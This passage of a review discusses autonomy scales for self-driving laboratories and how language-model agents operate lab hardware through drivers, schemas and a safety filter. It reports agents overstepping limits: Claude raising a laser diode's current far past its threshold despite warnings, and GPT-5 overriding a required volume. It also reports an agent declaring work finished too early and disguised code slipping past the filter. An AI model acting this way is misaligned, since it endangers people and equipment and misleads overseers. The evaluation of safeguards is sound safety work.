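A laboratory can have excellent robots and no say in what they do, or clever software and no robots. Tom, Schmid and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Driving Laboratories for Chemistry and Materials Science*, a long review in the journal *Chemical Reviews*, dealt with this by grading the two separately. Tobias and Wahab (2025), in *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*, summarise the grades:

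| Grade | Hardware | Software |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People do the experiments by hand | People choose the experiments |
| 1 | Machines do isolated tasks | The computer selects experiments for one cycle, within a range people set |
| 2 | Machines do a sequence of tasks | The computer selects experiments over many cycles, within a range people set |
| 3 | Machines do everything except restocking, resetting and maintenance | The computer sets the range as well as selecting the experiments |

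The two grades then combine into an overall level from 0 to 5. Level 4 requires at least grade 2 on both axes, and level 5 requires grade 3 on both. Systems with different abilities can get the same overall level. Robots that run a complete workflow designed by people are at level 2, and so is an algorithm that learns over many cycles while people do every experiment by hand. A laboratory manager choosing between those two would want to know the separate grades.

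Tobias and Wahab consider software the more important axis because, they argue, laboratory robots almost never do anything a human could not. That is true of single operations but less so of the amount of work, since it is hard to imagine technicians making as many growth measurements as Adam did.

Tobias and Wahab also describe a simpler scale adapted from the driving levels. A system counts as a self-driving laboratory from level 3, at which it can complete at least one cycle of research and needs people only when something unusual happens. At level 4 it also adjusts its hypotheses based on the results. Level 5 is a full artificial researcher, which nobody had built when Tobias and Wahab wrote.

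Even scales with nearly identical labels can grade the same system differently. Tobias and Wahab put a mobile robot chemist at level 3. It moved around a laboratory operating the equipment, ran 688 experiments in eight days and found better catalysts for making hydrogen from water. *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on the potential for artificial intelligence across chemistry* puts what appears to be the same robot at level 4, which in that review means automating entire workflows, including setting them up and adapting to unusual conditions. The robot did well by that standard, but Tobias and Wahab's level 4 requires a system to adjust hypotheses of a kind the robot did not have, because its search was purely statistical and used no theory of chemistry.

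### The user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades AI agents in general by the role left to the user. Its running example is an agent asked to help explain the economic impact of generative AI. Only the user's role changes from level to level, while the model, its software tools and the request stay the same.

1. **Operator:** The user plans and does the work. The agent suggests search terms or completes code, and takes no action without being asked.
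2. **Collaborator:** Both of them plan and work. The user can edit the plan or take over any task.
3. **Consultant:** The agent plans and works, and asks for expertise and preferences. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take over.
4. **Approver:** The agent asks for consent only in specified risky situations.
5. **Observer:** The user can only monitor.

The labels are easy to confuse with those of an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues (2023), which describes the AI's role instead of the user's. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces that scale, with "AI as a consultant" at level 2 and "AI as a collaborator" at level 3, the reverse of the order here. An AI consultant gives advice when asked, whereas an AI that treats its user as a consultant runs the project.

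Morris and colleagues expect autonomy to rise as systems become more capable. Feng and colleagues argue that the two are separate and that developers can decide how much autonomy a system has. Capability is how well an agent performs on tests, while autonomy is how far its developers have designed it to operate without the user. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must ask before every action, and a weak one can run unattended if its job is easy enough.

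They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which in practice depends on what an agent can access. An agent that can only use a calculator but works all day unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency. One that can browse the web, run code and write documents but keeps stopping for feedback has high agency and low autonomy. In a chemistry laboratory, then, there are three separate questions: how well a model chooses a catalyst, whether it waits for consent, and whether it is connected to the pump.

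Capability still matters when deciding how much autonomy to give a system, because an incapable system is a poor candidate for working alone. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) describes two ways capability and autonomy can be mismatched. One is under-reliance, as with the early Mars rovers. NASA did not trust them to use their full abilities, because a mistake would have been so expensive, so a large team of engineers directed them closely. The other is over-trust, which means letting a machine run freely in a situation it cannot handle.

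### Eve and Co-Scientist on each scale

Eve and Co-Scientist make a good test of an autonomy scale because their strengths hardly overlap. Eve ran its own experiments, while Co-Scientist only proposed ideas for people to test.

Two of the placements below come from the literature. Tobias and Wahab put Eve at level 4 on the driving-style scale, and Wei and colleagues list Co-Scientist among their examples of level 3. The rest are judgments based on each scale's definitions and what the systems did, with Eve considered in its learning mode.

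| Scale | Eve | Co-Scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank, 1 to 10 | 7 or higher | About 3 |
| Parasuraman and colleagues, four functions | High on all four, within narrow limits | High on information and analysis, partial on choice, none on action |
| King, 0 to 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Wei and colleagues, 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Tom and colleagues, 0 to 5 | 4 | No clear level |
| Tobias and Wahab, driving-style, 1 to 5 | 4 | 2 |
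| Feng and colleagues, 1 to 5 | About 5 | 2 for a whole study, higher for the computer work alone |

Eve ranks above Co-Scientist on King's scale but below it on Wei and colleagues' scale. King's level 3 requires a closed loop of physical experiments, which Eve had. His survey describes Co-Scientist's connection to experiments as "indirect" and lists the lack of a fully automated physical loop as a main limitation. Co-Scientist fits his level 2, where a system may propose hypotheses but people select, approve and pass on information.

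Wei and colleagues grade systems largely by where the hypothesis comes from. Eve belongs at level 2, where people supply the hypothesis, because its researchers chose the parasite genes and designed the tests. Co-Scientist produces its own hypotheses, but the survey's definition of level 3 also requires a system to design and execute experiments with minimal human intervention. Co-Scientist did not execute any, so it does not meet that definition, and King's placement more accurately reflects what it could do without people.

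Tie and colleagues view Co-Scientist differently, citing it as an example of collaboration between people and AI rather than of greater independence for the AI.

The hardware and software scale is hard to apply to Co-Scientist for a different reason. Co-Scientist's hardware grade is 0. Its idea generation resembles software grade 3, although people made the final choice of experiments. The published rubric appears to have no overall level for generative software combined with manual experiments, perhaps because its designers expected robots to arrive before generative software.

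Co-Scientist's level on the scale of Feng and colleagues depends on where the task begins and ends. If the task is to find a leukaemia drug, the scientists are collaborators who choose candidates and do all the bench work. If the task is only to produce a ranked list, they can type in a goal and wait, which makes them close to observers, as in the run where Co-Scientist received no expert feedback. Both descriptions are correct, and a developer who wanted a system to sound independent would choose the second.

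Eve's level also varied. The screen that identified TNP-470 did not use the learning cycle, so it would score below Eve's level in the table on any scale where choosing experiments raises the score.

### What the scales take for granted

Bradshaw and colleagues reject the assumption behind single-number scales that autonomy is one quantity. They distinguish self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, from self-directedness, freedom from outside control. A machine can have a lot of one and little of the other, as the Mars rovers did, and then it has no obvious place on a single scale.

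A task force of the US Defense Science Board advised the Pentagon to abandon the debate over levels of autonomy, after many organisations had submitted ideas about how level definitions could guide new designs. The task force objected that a mission consists of many functions, some running at the same time, and that people and computers can divide the work differently for each one. The same is true of laboratory work. An agent might adjust a flow rate without asking, wait for consent before heating a solvent and leave the interpretation to a chemist. Averaging the three into a single level would not give a safety officer any useful information.

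Single numbers are useful because regulators need something they can write into a rule. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* uses the levels of Feng and colleagues to help decide how strictly a company should control its agents. A scale of user roles suits this purpose better than a scale of scientific achievement, because an organisation can check from its permission settings whether a person must approve an action.

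Numbered levels also give the impression that higher is better. Shneiderman objects that one-dimensional scales assume more automation means less human control, so they have no place for a design that increases both. A University of Colorado summary of the seven myths gives the last as the belief that full autonomy is both possible and always desirable. An article from Technology and Society similarly argues that the driving levels make a poor roadmap because they point in one direction, with no assessment of whether the destination is desirable.

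Researchers do not always want the top level of autonomy. In a Toyota Research Institute survey about automation, which received 102 responses, materials scientists preferred partial automation to a full self-driving laboratory in some cases. *Data-Driven Materials Science for Energy-Sustainable Applications* reports that level 4 laboratories with a person in the loop tend to be preferable in practice. Feng and colleagues recommend their lowest level for expert work where mistakes have serious consequences, and see advantages in the two lowest levels when the user is trying to learn a skill.

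Higher autonomy can still be worth having for its own sake. *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs* describes how the most autonomous laboratories gain efficiency by running continuously and retraining their model after every experiment. If a person had to approve each experiment, the equipment would stand idle overnight. The case is stronger for distant spacecraft, which, unlike most laboratories, may have to respond to an emergency before a signal from Earth could reach them.

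Newer systems are not always at higher levels than older ones, though the numbering suggests a steady progression. Tobias and Wahab put a 1982 system for separating chemicals and a 1988 system for optimising reactions at level 3. Adam was at level 4 by 2009 and Eve by 2015, yet most present-day self-driving laboratories are at level 3. Progress since the 1980s has been enormous, but much of it has been in what systems can do at a given level. Tie and colleagues likewise describe the newest systems as developing in two directions, towards more autonomy and towards closer work with people.

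The steps between levels also differ in kind. A laboratory might get from King's level 2 to level 3 by connecting existing software to existing robots, but King does not think longer chains of tasks will be enough to reach the highest levels. A system would have to change how it represents a problem, invent new kinds of experiment, recognise when an instrument is inadequate and tell a failed theory from a failed experiment. Adam could do none of this in the case of the gene BCY1, where the likely explanation lay outside its model.

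King answers much of this criticism by treating the autonomy level as only one measure of a system, which researchers should report separately from capability, generality (the range of fields a system can work in), scale, reliability, the significance of its discoveries and the risk if it fails or someone misuses it. A level 3 system might make an important discovery while a level 5 system produces trivial or incorrect work. People might also keep a highly capable system under close supervision for safety or legal reasons.

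This is a good answer to the idea that a higher level is an achievement in itself. It is a weaker answer to the objection from Bradshaw and colleagues, because autonomy is still a single number, even alongside six other measures. The remedy is to combine King's list with the older practice, from Parasuraman and colleagues, of grading each function separately. Co-Scientist would then have high autonomy in generating hypotheses, less in choosing which to test, and none in running the tests, whatever overall level a survey gave it.

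## How a model's decision becomes a physical action

A language model's output is text, so a pump or a robot arm moves only when other software turns some of that text into a command. This software determines which instruments an agent can control, which values it can set and which of its commands need a person's approval.

### From text to a moving instrument

Suppose an agent is running an experiment and needs to warm a plate of samples to 37°C.

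| Step | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The model decides to warm the samples for ten minutes | The plan is unsuitable, or the model departs from it later |
| Structured request | The model writes the heater's name, the command "set temperature" and the value 37 in a fixed format | The request names the wrong device, value or unit |
| Validity check | Software confirms that the heater exists and that 37 is within its limits | The limit is missing or too generous |
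| Driver | The driver translates the request into the heater's own commands | The translation is wrong, or the device has no interface for software |
| Device | The heater warms the plate | The plate is missing or the wrong way round |
| Sensor reading | A thermometer returns 36.8 | It measures the metal block and not the liquid |
| Next decision | The model starts the timer or changes the setting | The model misreads a fault and makes it worse |

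The software that runs the agent gives the model a list of available commands and a format for using them. When the model writes a structured request, meaning text that matches this format, the software forwards it to the equipment as a command. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for this. *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D* (Buntz, 2026) describes MCP as an open standard that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, created in 2024 to connect AI applications with software tools and data.

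Mistakes in the request are usually easier to catch than mistakes in the plan or trouble with the equipment. A program can reject a request that names a heater the laboratory doesn't own or that doesn't fit a schema, which is a template of permitted fields and values. Experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5 used such a schema. The program can detect a bubble in a tube only if the bubble changes a sensor reading.

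Coscientist (unrelated to Google's Co-Scientist), a chemistry agent that Daniil Boiko and three colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2023, was an early demonstration that a language model could run laboratory equipment. It used OpenAI's GPT-4 to plan experiments, search the web and equipment manuals, and write code that operated the instruments. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, list it among the systems that turned goals in ordinary language into procedures and refined those procedures using measured results. FAHRENHEIT had controlled an electrochemical cell 33 years before Coscientist, but only with procedures that its programmers had written for that cell.

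### The Model Hardware Standard

An agent that can write control code still needs instruments that will accept it. Most laboratory devices have their own programming interface and do not communicate with each other. Virginie Ruetten's microscope at the Janelia Research Campus, a biomedical research centre in Virginia, needed seven programs from different vendors, which someone had to start in a fixed order.

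Anthropic and Janelia began the Model Hardware Standard (MHS) to deal with this problem, and Anthropic opened a research preview to selected laboratories and manufacturers in August 2026. The standard centres on a common form of driver with two basic kinds of command. "Read" gets a value from the device, such as its temperature, and "write" sets one. The same commands work for a microscope or a robot arm, so each device needs one driver instead of a separate link to every other device.

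The driver also holds information that a model could not get from the device's code. For example, a robot arm's weight affects how to move it safely, but that weight may be recorded only in a paper manual or known only to a technician. Users write such facts into the driver as plain-language tags, or an agent interviews them and fills in the tags. The driver then produces a reference file that lists what the device measures, what an agent may adjust and which safety limits the driver will enforce.

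An agent can send commands through MCP, a command line or code files that it writes. Code files are for work that lasts many hours or needs faster reactions than a model can manage. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude moved a laser beam slightly, checked its new position through a camera and repeated this until it learned how the controls behaved. It then wrote a script that aligned the laser with a single command, without further reasoning from the model.

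MHS came after another common language for laboratory equipment, the open standard SiLA 2, which has existed since 2018. noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, a software company's blog post that draws on the partners' longer accounts, argues that the new element in MHS is a device description written for a model to read, with the physical constraints and safety limits included. At the end of August, Anthropic had not published the text of the standard or a written security model, so outsiders could judge MHS only by the pilots.

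### A laser that recovers without the agent

The most detailed pilot took place at QuEra, a Boston company whose quantum computers use lasers to control atoms. Each laser must stay at an exact frequency, and layers of automatic feedback hold it there. A knock or an electrical disturbance can break this "lock", which stops the computer. Recovery is difficult because the laser can settle at a wrong frequency and appear to be locked. An expert needs five to ten minutes to restore the lock, sometimes after driving to the laboratory at night.

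Four QuEra specialists had already written a recovery script. It worked 58% of the time and took about 150 seconds per attempt, according to noze. The script copied, step by step, what a person does at the bench, and it could handle only the failures the specialists had thought of.

The company then gave the problem to Claude, working through MHS on a test system with about $700,000 of hardware. Separate copies of the model took four roles. One proposed a change to the recovery procedure, another wrote it into the script, another ran the script on the real laser, and the last read the log and decided what to change next. They repeated this cycle hundreds of times overnight. The new script's main improvement was to read the instruments before doing anything. If the frequency had barely moved, it adjusted only one or two controls.

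In the final test, the engineers disturbed the laser in seven ways, 100 times each, without giving the script any information about what they had done. QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) reports that the script recovered the lock in 695 of the 700 trials. Recovery took 0.9 to 5.4 seconds for most kinds of fault and 10 to 14 seconds for the hardest. The script correctly reported the five failures, which QuEra attributes to a condition of the test equipment. People walking and working in the laboratory also unintentionally caused the laser to lose its frequency 43 times, and it recovered automatically each time.

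Claude designed and tested the script but took no part in these recoveries. The finished script is ordinary automation because it is a conventional program that engineers could inspect before relying on it.

During development, however, Claude was an autonomous actor. QuEra says engineers set the scope, reviewed every step and decided what counted as proof. If the agent ran experiments unattended all night, they must have reviewed some of those steps only afterwards. Their review was still useful, because the engineer responsible for the laser more than once stopped the agent from pursuing an idea that looked right but was wrong.

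Claude also tuned the 12 interdependent settings of the feedback that holds the lock. It tried about 12,500 combinations and reversed any that broke the lock. Before tuning, the laser lost its lock 1.6 times an hour. Afterwards, it ran for about 19 hours without losing it. When measured on a separate instrument that the agent could not influence, its settings matched an experienced specialist's across most of the range and removed a source of noise that the specialist's tuning had left. Unlike the recovery script, this work still needs the agent.

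### Faults in the physical world

Carnegie Mellon University's pilot tested whether the system would stop when something was wrong. The team connected a liquid handler (a robot that pipettes), a plate reader, a robot arm and several cameras, spread across three computers with incompatible interfaces. The team could operate the plate reader only through its on-screen controls. Writing the drivers and the software to coordinate the devices took about eight hours, while a vendor usually needs several weeks.

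The researchers then created six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy plate reader, a disconnected camera, a device that did not respond and an active emergency stop. According to noze, the system blocked all six before any device moved. This is the right kind of test and the result is encouraging, but six faults are a small sample. Each fault also put some part of the equipment in a state that software could recognise, and the test did not cover commands that were valid but unwise.

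The same agent also made a scientific decision without approval. It was measuring how a response changed with a substance's concentration, and the first results reached their maximum too early to give a good curve. The agent discarded the plate, halved the highest concentration to 100 micrograms per millilitre, repeated the experiment on a fresh plate and accepted the new result. If the agent is wrong in a closed loop like this, the laboratory loses a plate, which most laboratories can afford.

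At the drug company Genentech, Claude mistook a physical problem for a software failure while adjusting the speed at which a robot pipetted water and a protein solution for a standard test of protein concentration. It found speeds that Genentech's experts considered reasonable, about 140 microlitres a second for water and 10 for the protein solution, and recovered by itself when the robot failed to pick up pipette tips. But the protein solution foamed, and the bubbles disturbed the robot's level sensors. Claude responded to the resulting errors by trying again in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid and, as Buntz reports, produced more foam.

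After people explained that bubbles were the cause and told Claude to move to a clean well and mix less, it did so for the rest of the run. The team saved the lesson as reusable instructions. A limit on pipetting speed might not have helped, because every retry could have been within the limit. The model had misdiagnosed the problem, and a person who could see the foam would probably have spotted the mistake immediately.

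A camera can sometimes supply the missing information. Tetsuwan Scientific, another company in the preview, used a camera to detect bubbles in a tube held by a robot arm. Its system looked for other connected devices and messaged the staff to propose spinning the tube gently in a centrifuge. Automata (2026), which sells laboratory automation, demonstrated a recovery that needed no human reply. When a robot arm could not find a rack of tubes, Claude used cameras to locate it and proposed a sequence of movements to retrieve it. Automata's scheduling software assessed the proposal, ran it and checked the camera again. Misplaced items account for about 80% of the errors involving the company's robot arm, so even this narrow ability could save many interrupted runs.

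### Warnings and numbers

In 2026 an experimental physicist tested whether written instructions alone could keep an agent within a safe range. The equipment was a power supply, a light meter and a laser diode from a $7 pack of ten. A laser diode glows weakly at low current and produces a bright laser beam, or "lases", above a threshold current. The physicist asked Claude Opus 4.5 to estimate the threshold without making the diode lase.

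General warnings did not work. Claude usually began by raising the current in large steps to find the approximate threshold, which took the diode past it, even when the prompt warned of danger to the eyes of people in the room. A stronger warning in capital letters, which also gave Claude permission to abandon the task, produced a run without lasing, but only because Claude failed to turn up the voltage. Meanwhile, it raised the current setting to 2.2 amps, nearly 200 times the true threshold, without checking why the light had not changed.

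Asking for a written plan worked no better. The physicist tried this prompt six times, and Claude never followed its plan. The diode lased in five of the runs, and in the sixth it was again an accident that it didn't. In one plan, Claude described a reading in milliwatts as a sign of lasing. It then started at 20 milliamps, read 6.14 milliwatts and treated that as the normal level.

Only one prompt led to a real success. It included the usual threshold range for such diodes (5 to 20 milliamps), the correct voltage, a maximum light reading of 0.5 milliwatts, and an instruction to find a safe lower bound instead of an accurate estimate. Claude began at 1 milliamp, took smaller steps as the light increased, and stopped at a reading of 0.385 milliwatts. It reported a lower bound of 10 milliamps.

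Numbers in the prompt therefore worked better than warnings, though the evidence is thin. The successful prompt ran once and differed from the others in several ways. Another prompt with the 0.5-milliwatt limit led Claude to recognise its mistakes and reduce the current, but the diode still lased three times. Newer models may also follow their own plans more reliably than this one.

From the start, the command for setting the current accepted only values from 0 to 5 amps, a range that suited the power supply. The diode's lasing threshold was about 12 milliamps, so this limit was roughly 400 times too high to prevent lasing, and in one run Claude raised the current to the full 5 amps. A 5-milliamp cap would have kept the diode safe whatever the prompt contained, but it would also have prevented Claude from measuring the threshold. When an experiment is meant to find a boundary, nobody can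 set an exact limit in advance, and a cautious limit may stop the experiment before it reaches that boundary.

### A gate in front of the hardware

Wang and colleagues, at Duke University and the University of Maryland, built a system that checks an agent's code before it reaches the equipment. Their experiments use trapped ions, which are charged atoms that electric fields hold in a vacuum while lasers cool and control them. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, writes new control scripts instead of choosing from routines that people have prepared. Each script goes through a separate program, the safety filter:

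1. The filter scans the code for forbidden operations, such as attempts to run other programs on the host computer.
2. It runs the script in a simulator, which lists every operation the hardware would perform.
3. It compares each operation with limits that the operator has set for that device.
4. If every operation passes, it issues a token, a digital permit that is valid once and only for that exact script.

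The control software receives only scripts that have a token. The simulation matters because the final values may not appear in the code. For example, a script may calculate a voltage or build up a long exposure through repeated pulses.

People must approve actions that risk permanent damage or heavy losses, such as switching off the field that holds the ions. They must also approve commands to instruments that the simulator cannot represent. The filter blocks every script that operates the oxygen valve, and the agent has no connection to the oven that supplies atoms.

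This design slightly restricts the experiments the agent can run. The simulator is set up so that the light detector always reads zero, so when a script's next operation depends on a measurement, it follows only one of the possible paths. The filter cannot check the other paths, and it rejects such scripts when it detects them. The agent can still use the results of one run to write the script for the next, but it cannot write code that reacts to an ion within billionths of a second.

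Within these limits, the agent built a working set of five calibration procedures from short requests. The operator gave advice on only one, which cooled the ions' motion. He or she asked for better statistics and a faster sequence, and the agent cut the time from about 80 milliseconds to 19. The agent then worked on canceling magnetic interference from the building's power supply. Its correction extended the lifetime of the ion's quantum signal from about 180 microseconds to about 1.5 milliseconds, but it needed repeated help. It kept refining a method that had stopped improving and declared the work finished too early. The model answered the same problems correctly when the team later posed them as separate questions, without the long history of the experiment.

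The team tested the filter with 1,932 scripts and ran about 250 tests of its internal software. The filter approved all 631 ordinary calibration scripts in the set and rejected every undisguised attempt to exceed a configured limit. Some deliberately disguised code got through, although QLab's *Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?*, the Maryland laboratory's summary, describes the filter as blocking every unsafe request. The simulator also doesn't reproduce some features of the devices, and one software route still avoids the review. Wang and colleagues designed the filter to catch an agent's honest mistakes, and the results are strong for that purpose. They plan to replace its list of forbidden operations with a list of permitted ones so that it can resist a determined attacker.

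### Who sets the limits, and what waiting costs

A limit in the driver applies to every command that goes through it, whichever model sent the command and whatever reasoning led to it, while a limit in a prompt works only if the model checks each action against it. Driver limits are especially important for code files, since a script may send thousands of commands without a model checking any of them. The trapped-ion filter applies its limits one step before the driver for the same reason, and it makes its decisions without a language model.

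People still have to set the limits. Under MHS, device makers and the laboratory staff who describe their equipment do this. In the trapped-ion system, the operator sets them, including any limit on a combination, such as the total power of several beams that meet at one point. The operator can forget such a limit or leave out a whole device. Wang and colleagues say the filter blocks scripts that use devices without limits, but they also report that channels the operator had not declared could pass. If the operator tightens a limit, scripts approved under the old one remain approved until the operator cancels them. Badly set limits therefore raise questions of liability as well as engineering.

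Hardware limits cannot determine whether an experiment makes sense. A script can keep every voltage within range and measure nothing of interest, and Genentech's agent made more foam with an ordinary pipetting robot. Approval points let a person catch such mistakes, but they take time. QuEra's agent often stopped to ask for consent before actions it judged even slightly risky, and some experiments sat idle all night because nobody was there to answer. The agent could complete hundreds of cycles in a night, so one unanswered question could prevent more experiments than a human team would run in weeks. QuEra's engineers still preferred too much caution to too little, which is sensible when one mistake could damage expensive hardware.

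QuEra's arrangement was risky because the model decided when to ask. An agent that stops for harmless actions might also carry on through a dangerous one, as Claude did with the laser diode. Fixed rules are more predictable. The trapped-ion filter automatically approves routine scripts at any hour and refers particular kinds of action to a person. But the operator can also issue a reusable token, so that the agent need not ask each time it adjusts the instrument that cancels magnetic interference. The operator has then approved a type of action rather than each step, and the agent acts autonomously until the token runs out.

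## Who decided what in recent closed-loop experiments

An agent's limits and approval points determine which decisions it may make, but finding out which ones it actually made requires looking at particular experiments. Three projects published in 2026 are useful here because each team presented its system as a closed loop or a step towards one. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks had GPT-5 search for a cheaper way to make a protein. Google's Co-Scientist wrote recipes for a furnace that grows very thin crystals. Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden added language models to the robot Eve and used it to study yeast.

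*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) treats proposing an experiment, executing it and validating the result as separate responsibilities. ChemAgents, for example, physically carried out seven chemistry tasks. This showed that it could execute prescribed work, but did not independently confirm what it had made.

### How GPT-5 ran experiments

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins without living cells. Technicians break open bacteria and keep the contents, called the lysate, which include the machinery that builds proteins. They add DNA that encodes the protein they want, along with salts, energy sources and chemical building blocks. The best amount of each ingredient depends on the amounts of the others.

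In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues gave GPT-5 the goal of lowering the cost of the mixture per gram of protein. This cost is the price of a litre of mixture divided by the grams of protein it produces, so a better recipe can either cost less or yield more. The test protein glows green, so a machine can measure the yield from each sample's brightness.

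Each cycle had five stages:

1. GPT-5 designed a plate of 384 small wells, usually with 78 different mixtures in four copies each, plus controls.
2. A schema checked the layout, the number of copies, the available ingredients and the permitted volumes.
3. A scoring method selected some of the valid designs.
4. Ginkgo's software turned the designs into instructions for its cloud laboratory in Boston, where robots mixed the ingredients, incubated the plates and measured the brightness.
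5. The results went back to GPT-5, which wrote a notebook entry and designed more plates.

Smith and colleagues do not describe anyone approving individual mixtures. GPT-5 was therefore an autonomous actor, but only in choosing what went into the wells. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robots' protocols, which fixed the total volume and the amounts of lysate and DNA. The team says it did this to keep GPT-5 working on the biology instead of debugging robots.

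The designs were also selected automatically. In Steps 0 to 2, another language model, acting as the head of a laboratory, critiqued them. In Steps 3 and 4, the team selected at random from the valid designs, and in Step 5 the team graded GPT-5's reasoning against criteria written by human experts. The simulated laboratory head did not obviously help. Some of the best mixtures came from designs it had scored poorly, and costs kept falling after the team stopped using it.

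The schema worked well, and the team found fundamental flaws in only two of the 480 plates after running them. In one, GPT-5 overrode the required volume of a base solution to make room for other ingredients, so the wells received too much liquid. The team added a check to prevent this. In the other, GPT-5 converted nanolitres to microlitres incorrectly, which left only glucose and ribose in its mixtures, so they produced no protein. This plate passed the schema because its design still met every rule about format and volume.

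These two plates are the basis for the team's statement that hallucinations affected less than 1% of executed designs. The figure excludes designs that the schema rejected. The team asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as needed because some would fail.

### Steps 0 to 5

The campaign lasted six months and had six steps, the last three of which took two months.

| Step | Plates | Different mixtures | What was new | Result |
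|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 began with no examples or earlier results | A starting point, with large differences between copies of the same mixture |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from Step 0 | Cheaper mixtures with similar yields |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Some ingredients that GPT-5 had requested | Cheaper mixtures with higher yields |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | New DNA and lysate, internet access, software, fuller data and a rival team's paper | A jump in both cost and yield |
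| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Results from Step 3 | Further improvement in both |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Selection by expert criteria | Similar mixture costs and much higher yields |

GPT-5's notebook entries summarised the data, noted surprising results and proposed new hypotheses. Some of them led people to act. Early entries, for example, reported that yields from copies of the same mixture typically varied by more than 40% of the average. Staff investigated by hand, found that some solutions were hard to dispense accurately and others formed solid particles, and fixed both problems.

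The entries also contained so many suggestions for ingredients the laboratory did not stock that the team asked GPT-5 to rank them. The team then bought the ingredients that were commercially available, which excluded most of the suggested enzymes.

These suggestions are good evidence that GPT-5 contributed useful chemistry. It had identified nucleotide triphosphates, the energy-rich building blocks of RNA, as a major expense and proposed cheaper substitutes. Several of these, including ribose and nucleotide monophosphates, were central to the rival recipe that the team later gave it. Olsen and colleagues had posted that recipe on 1 August 2025, six days before OpenAI released GPT-5, so it is unlikely to have been in the model's training data.

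### What people changed

GPT-5 did not improve the process alone. People changed the materials, the available ingredients and the information it received.

| Change | When | Evidence of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reformulated stock solutions | During Step 0 | The median spread between copies fell to 17% |
| More than 20 suggested ingredients considered, and the available ones bought | Steps 2 and 3 | Several appear in the best mixtures, but GPT-5 used them sparingly at first |
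| A new plasmid, the ring of DNA that encodes the protein | After Step 2 | No separate measurement |
| A better method of preparing lysate | After Step 2 | No separate measurement |
| Internet access, a computer and data-analysis software | Step 3 | No separate measurement |
| The paper by Olsen and colleagues, with its supplementary data | Step 3 | No separate measurement |
| Fuller data, including dispensing errors and actual incubation times | Step 3 | No separate measurement |

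The last five changes came between Steps 2 and 3, when performance jumped, and Smith and colleagues credit the jump to all five together. The team could have separated some of their effects with little extra work. Rerunning the best Step 2 mixtures with the new plasmid and lysate would have shown how much of the gain came from better materials. Giving the rival paper to one copy of GPT-5 and withholding it from another would have shown how much the paper helped.

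OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) correctly emphasises that GPT-5 set a new record within three rounds of being given a computer, a browser and relevant papers. But it mentions the improvements to the materials only as "protocol improvements" that required human oversight, so a reader could easily conclude that the software and papers explain the record.

The routine work also took many people, although Smith and colleagues describe "human intervention" as largely limited to preparing and loading materials. Eight people prepared, loaded and unloaded materials or did manual experiments, another eight prepared batches of lysate, and six monitored the laboratory remotely.

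### Where the saving came from

The headline result is a 40% fall in cost, from $698 to $422 per gram. The recipe from Olsen and colleagues cost $1,676 a litre and yielded 2.4 grams per litre. GPT-5's cheapest recipe yielded 3.04 grams per litre, so at $422 a gram it cost about $1,283 a litre.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much each change would have saved on its own in the Olsen recipe.

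| Change to the Olsen recipe | Approximate cost per gram |
|---|---|
| None | $698 |
| Cheaper reagents (everything except lysate and DNA) | $671 |
| Less lysate and DNA | $562 |
| Higher yield | $551 |
| All three | $422 |

The protocol, not GPT-5, set the smaller amounts of lysate and DNA. It fixed lysate at 25% of the volume, compared with 30% in the Olsen recipe, and DNA at 5 nanomolar, compared with about 8.7. These are the two most expensive ingredients. They make up more than 90% of the Olsen recipe's cost and account for more than four-fifths of the fall in the price per litre.

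The higher yield could have come from GPT-5's choice of ingredients, the team's plasmid and lysate, or both. Only the cheaper reagents are clearly due to GPT-5's choices, which it made with the Olsen paper available.

This breakdown probably undervalues GPT-5. A mixture with less lysate and DNA might well produce less protein, which would have made the savings on both worth little. GPT-5's recipes produced more protein, so they may have made the smaller amounts practical. Making the Olsen recipe with Ginkgo's lysate and DNA would have tested this directly, but the comparison relies on figures that Olsen and colleagues reported from their own laboratory.

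The $422 figure also came from outside the automated loop. GPT-5's experiments ran in the 384-well plates, where less oxygen reaches the mixture and yields are much lower. The team chose a varied group of the best mixtures, and people retested them by hand in 2-millilitre tubes. In the plates, the recipe behind the $422 figure yielded only 0.29 grams a litre, slightly more than the estimated 0.25 for the Olsen recipe.

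Another of GPT-5's recipes looks more useful for an automated laboratory. It cost $430 a gram in tubes and yielded 0.72 grams a litre in plates, nearly three times the yield of the Olsen recipe. The plate yield is uncertain because the standard deviation across eight replicates was 0.38 grams a litre.

The savings may not carry over to other proteins. The team tried one of the leading recipes on 12 others. A standard laboratory test clearly showed six of them, and a more sensitive method detected nine.

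GPT-5's explanations of its results need similar caution. In Step 5, mixtures with spermidine, a cheap compound that may stabilise RNA and DNA, had a median yield of 0.253 grams a litre, compared with 0.131 without it. But GPT-5 chose which mixtures received spermidine and may have mainly picked ones that were already promising. Smith and colleagues call its explanations plausible and say they need further experiments. People also guided GPT-5 when it drew these conclusions, and they checked the medians themselves.

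### The missing comparison

The study's biggest gap is that Smith and colleagues report no comparison with another method of choosing experiments. A conventional optimiser could have selected mixtures as Eve selected drug compounds, using the same ingredients, robots and number of plates. Other researchers had already used machine learning to optimise cell-free protein synthesis, so a suitable method was available for comparison.

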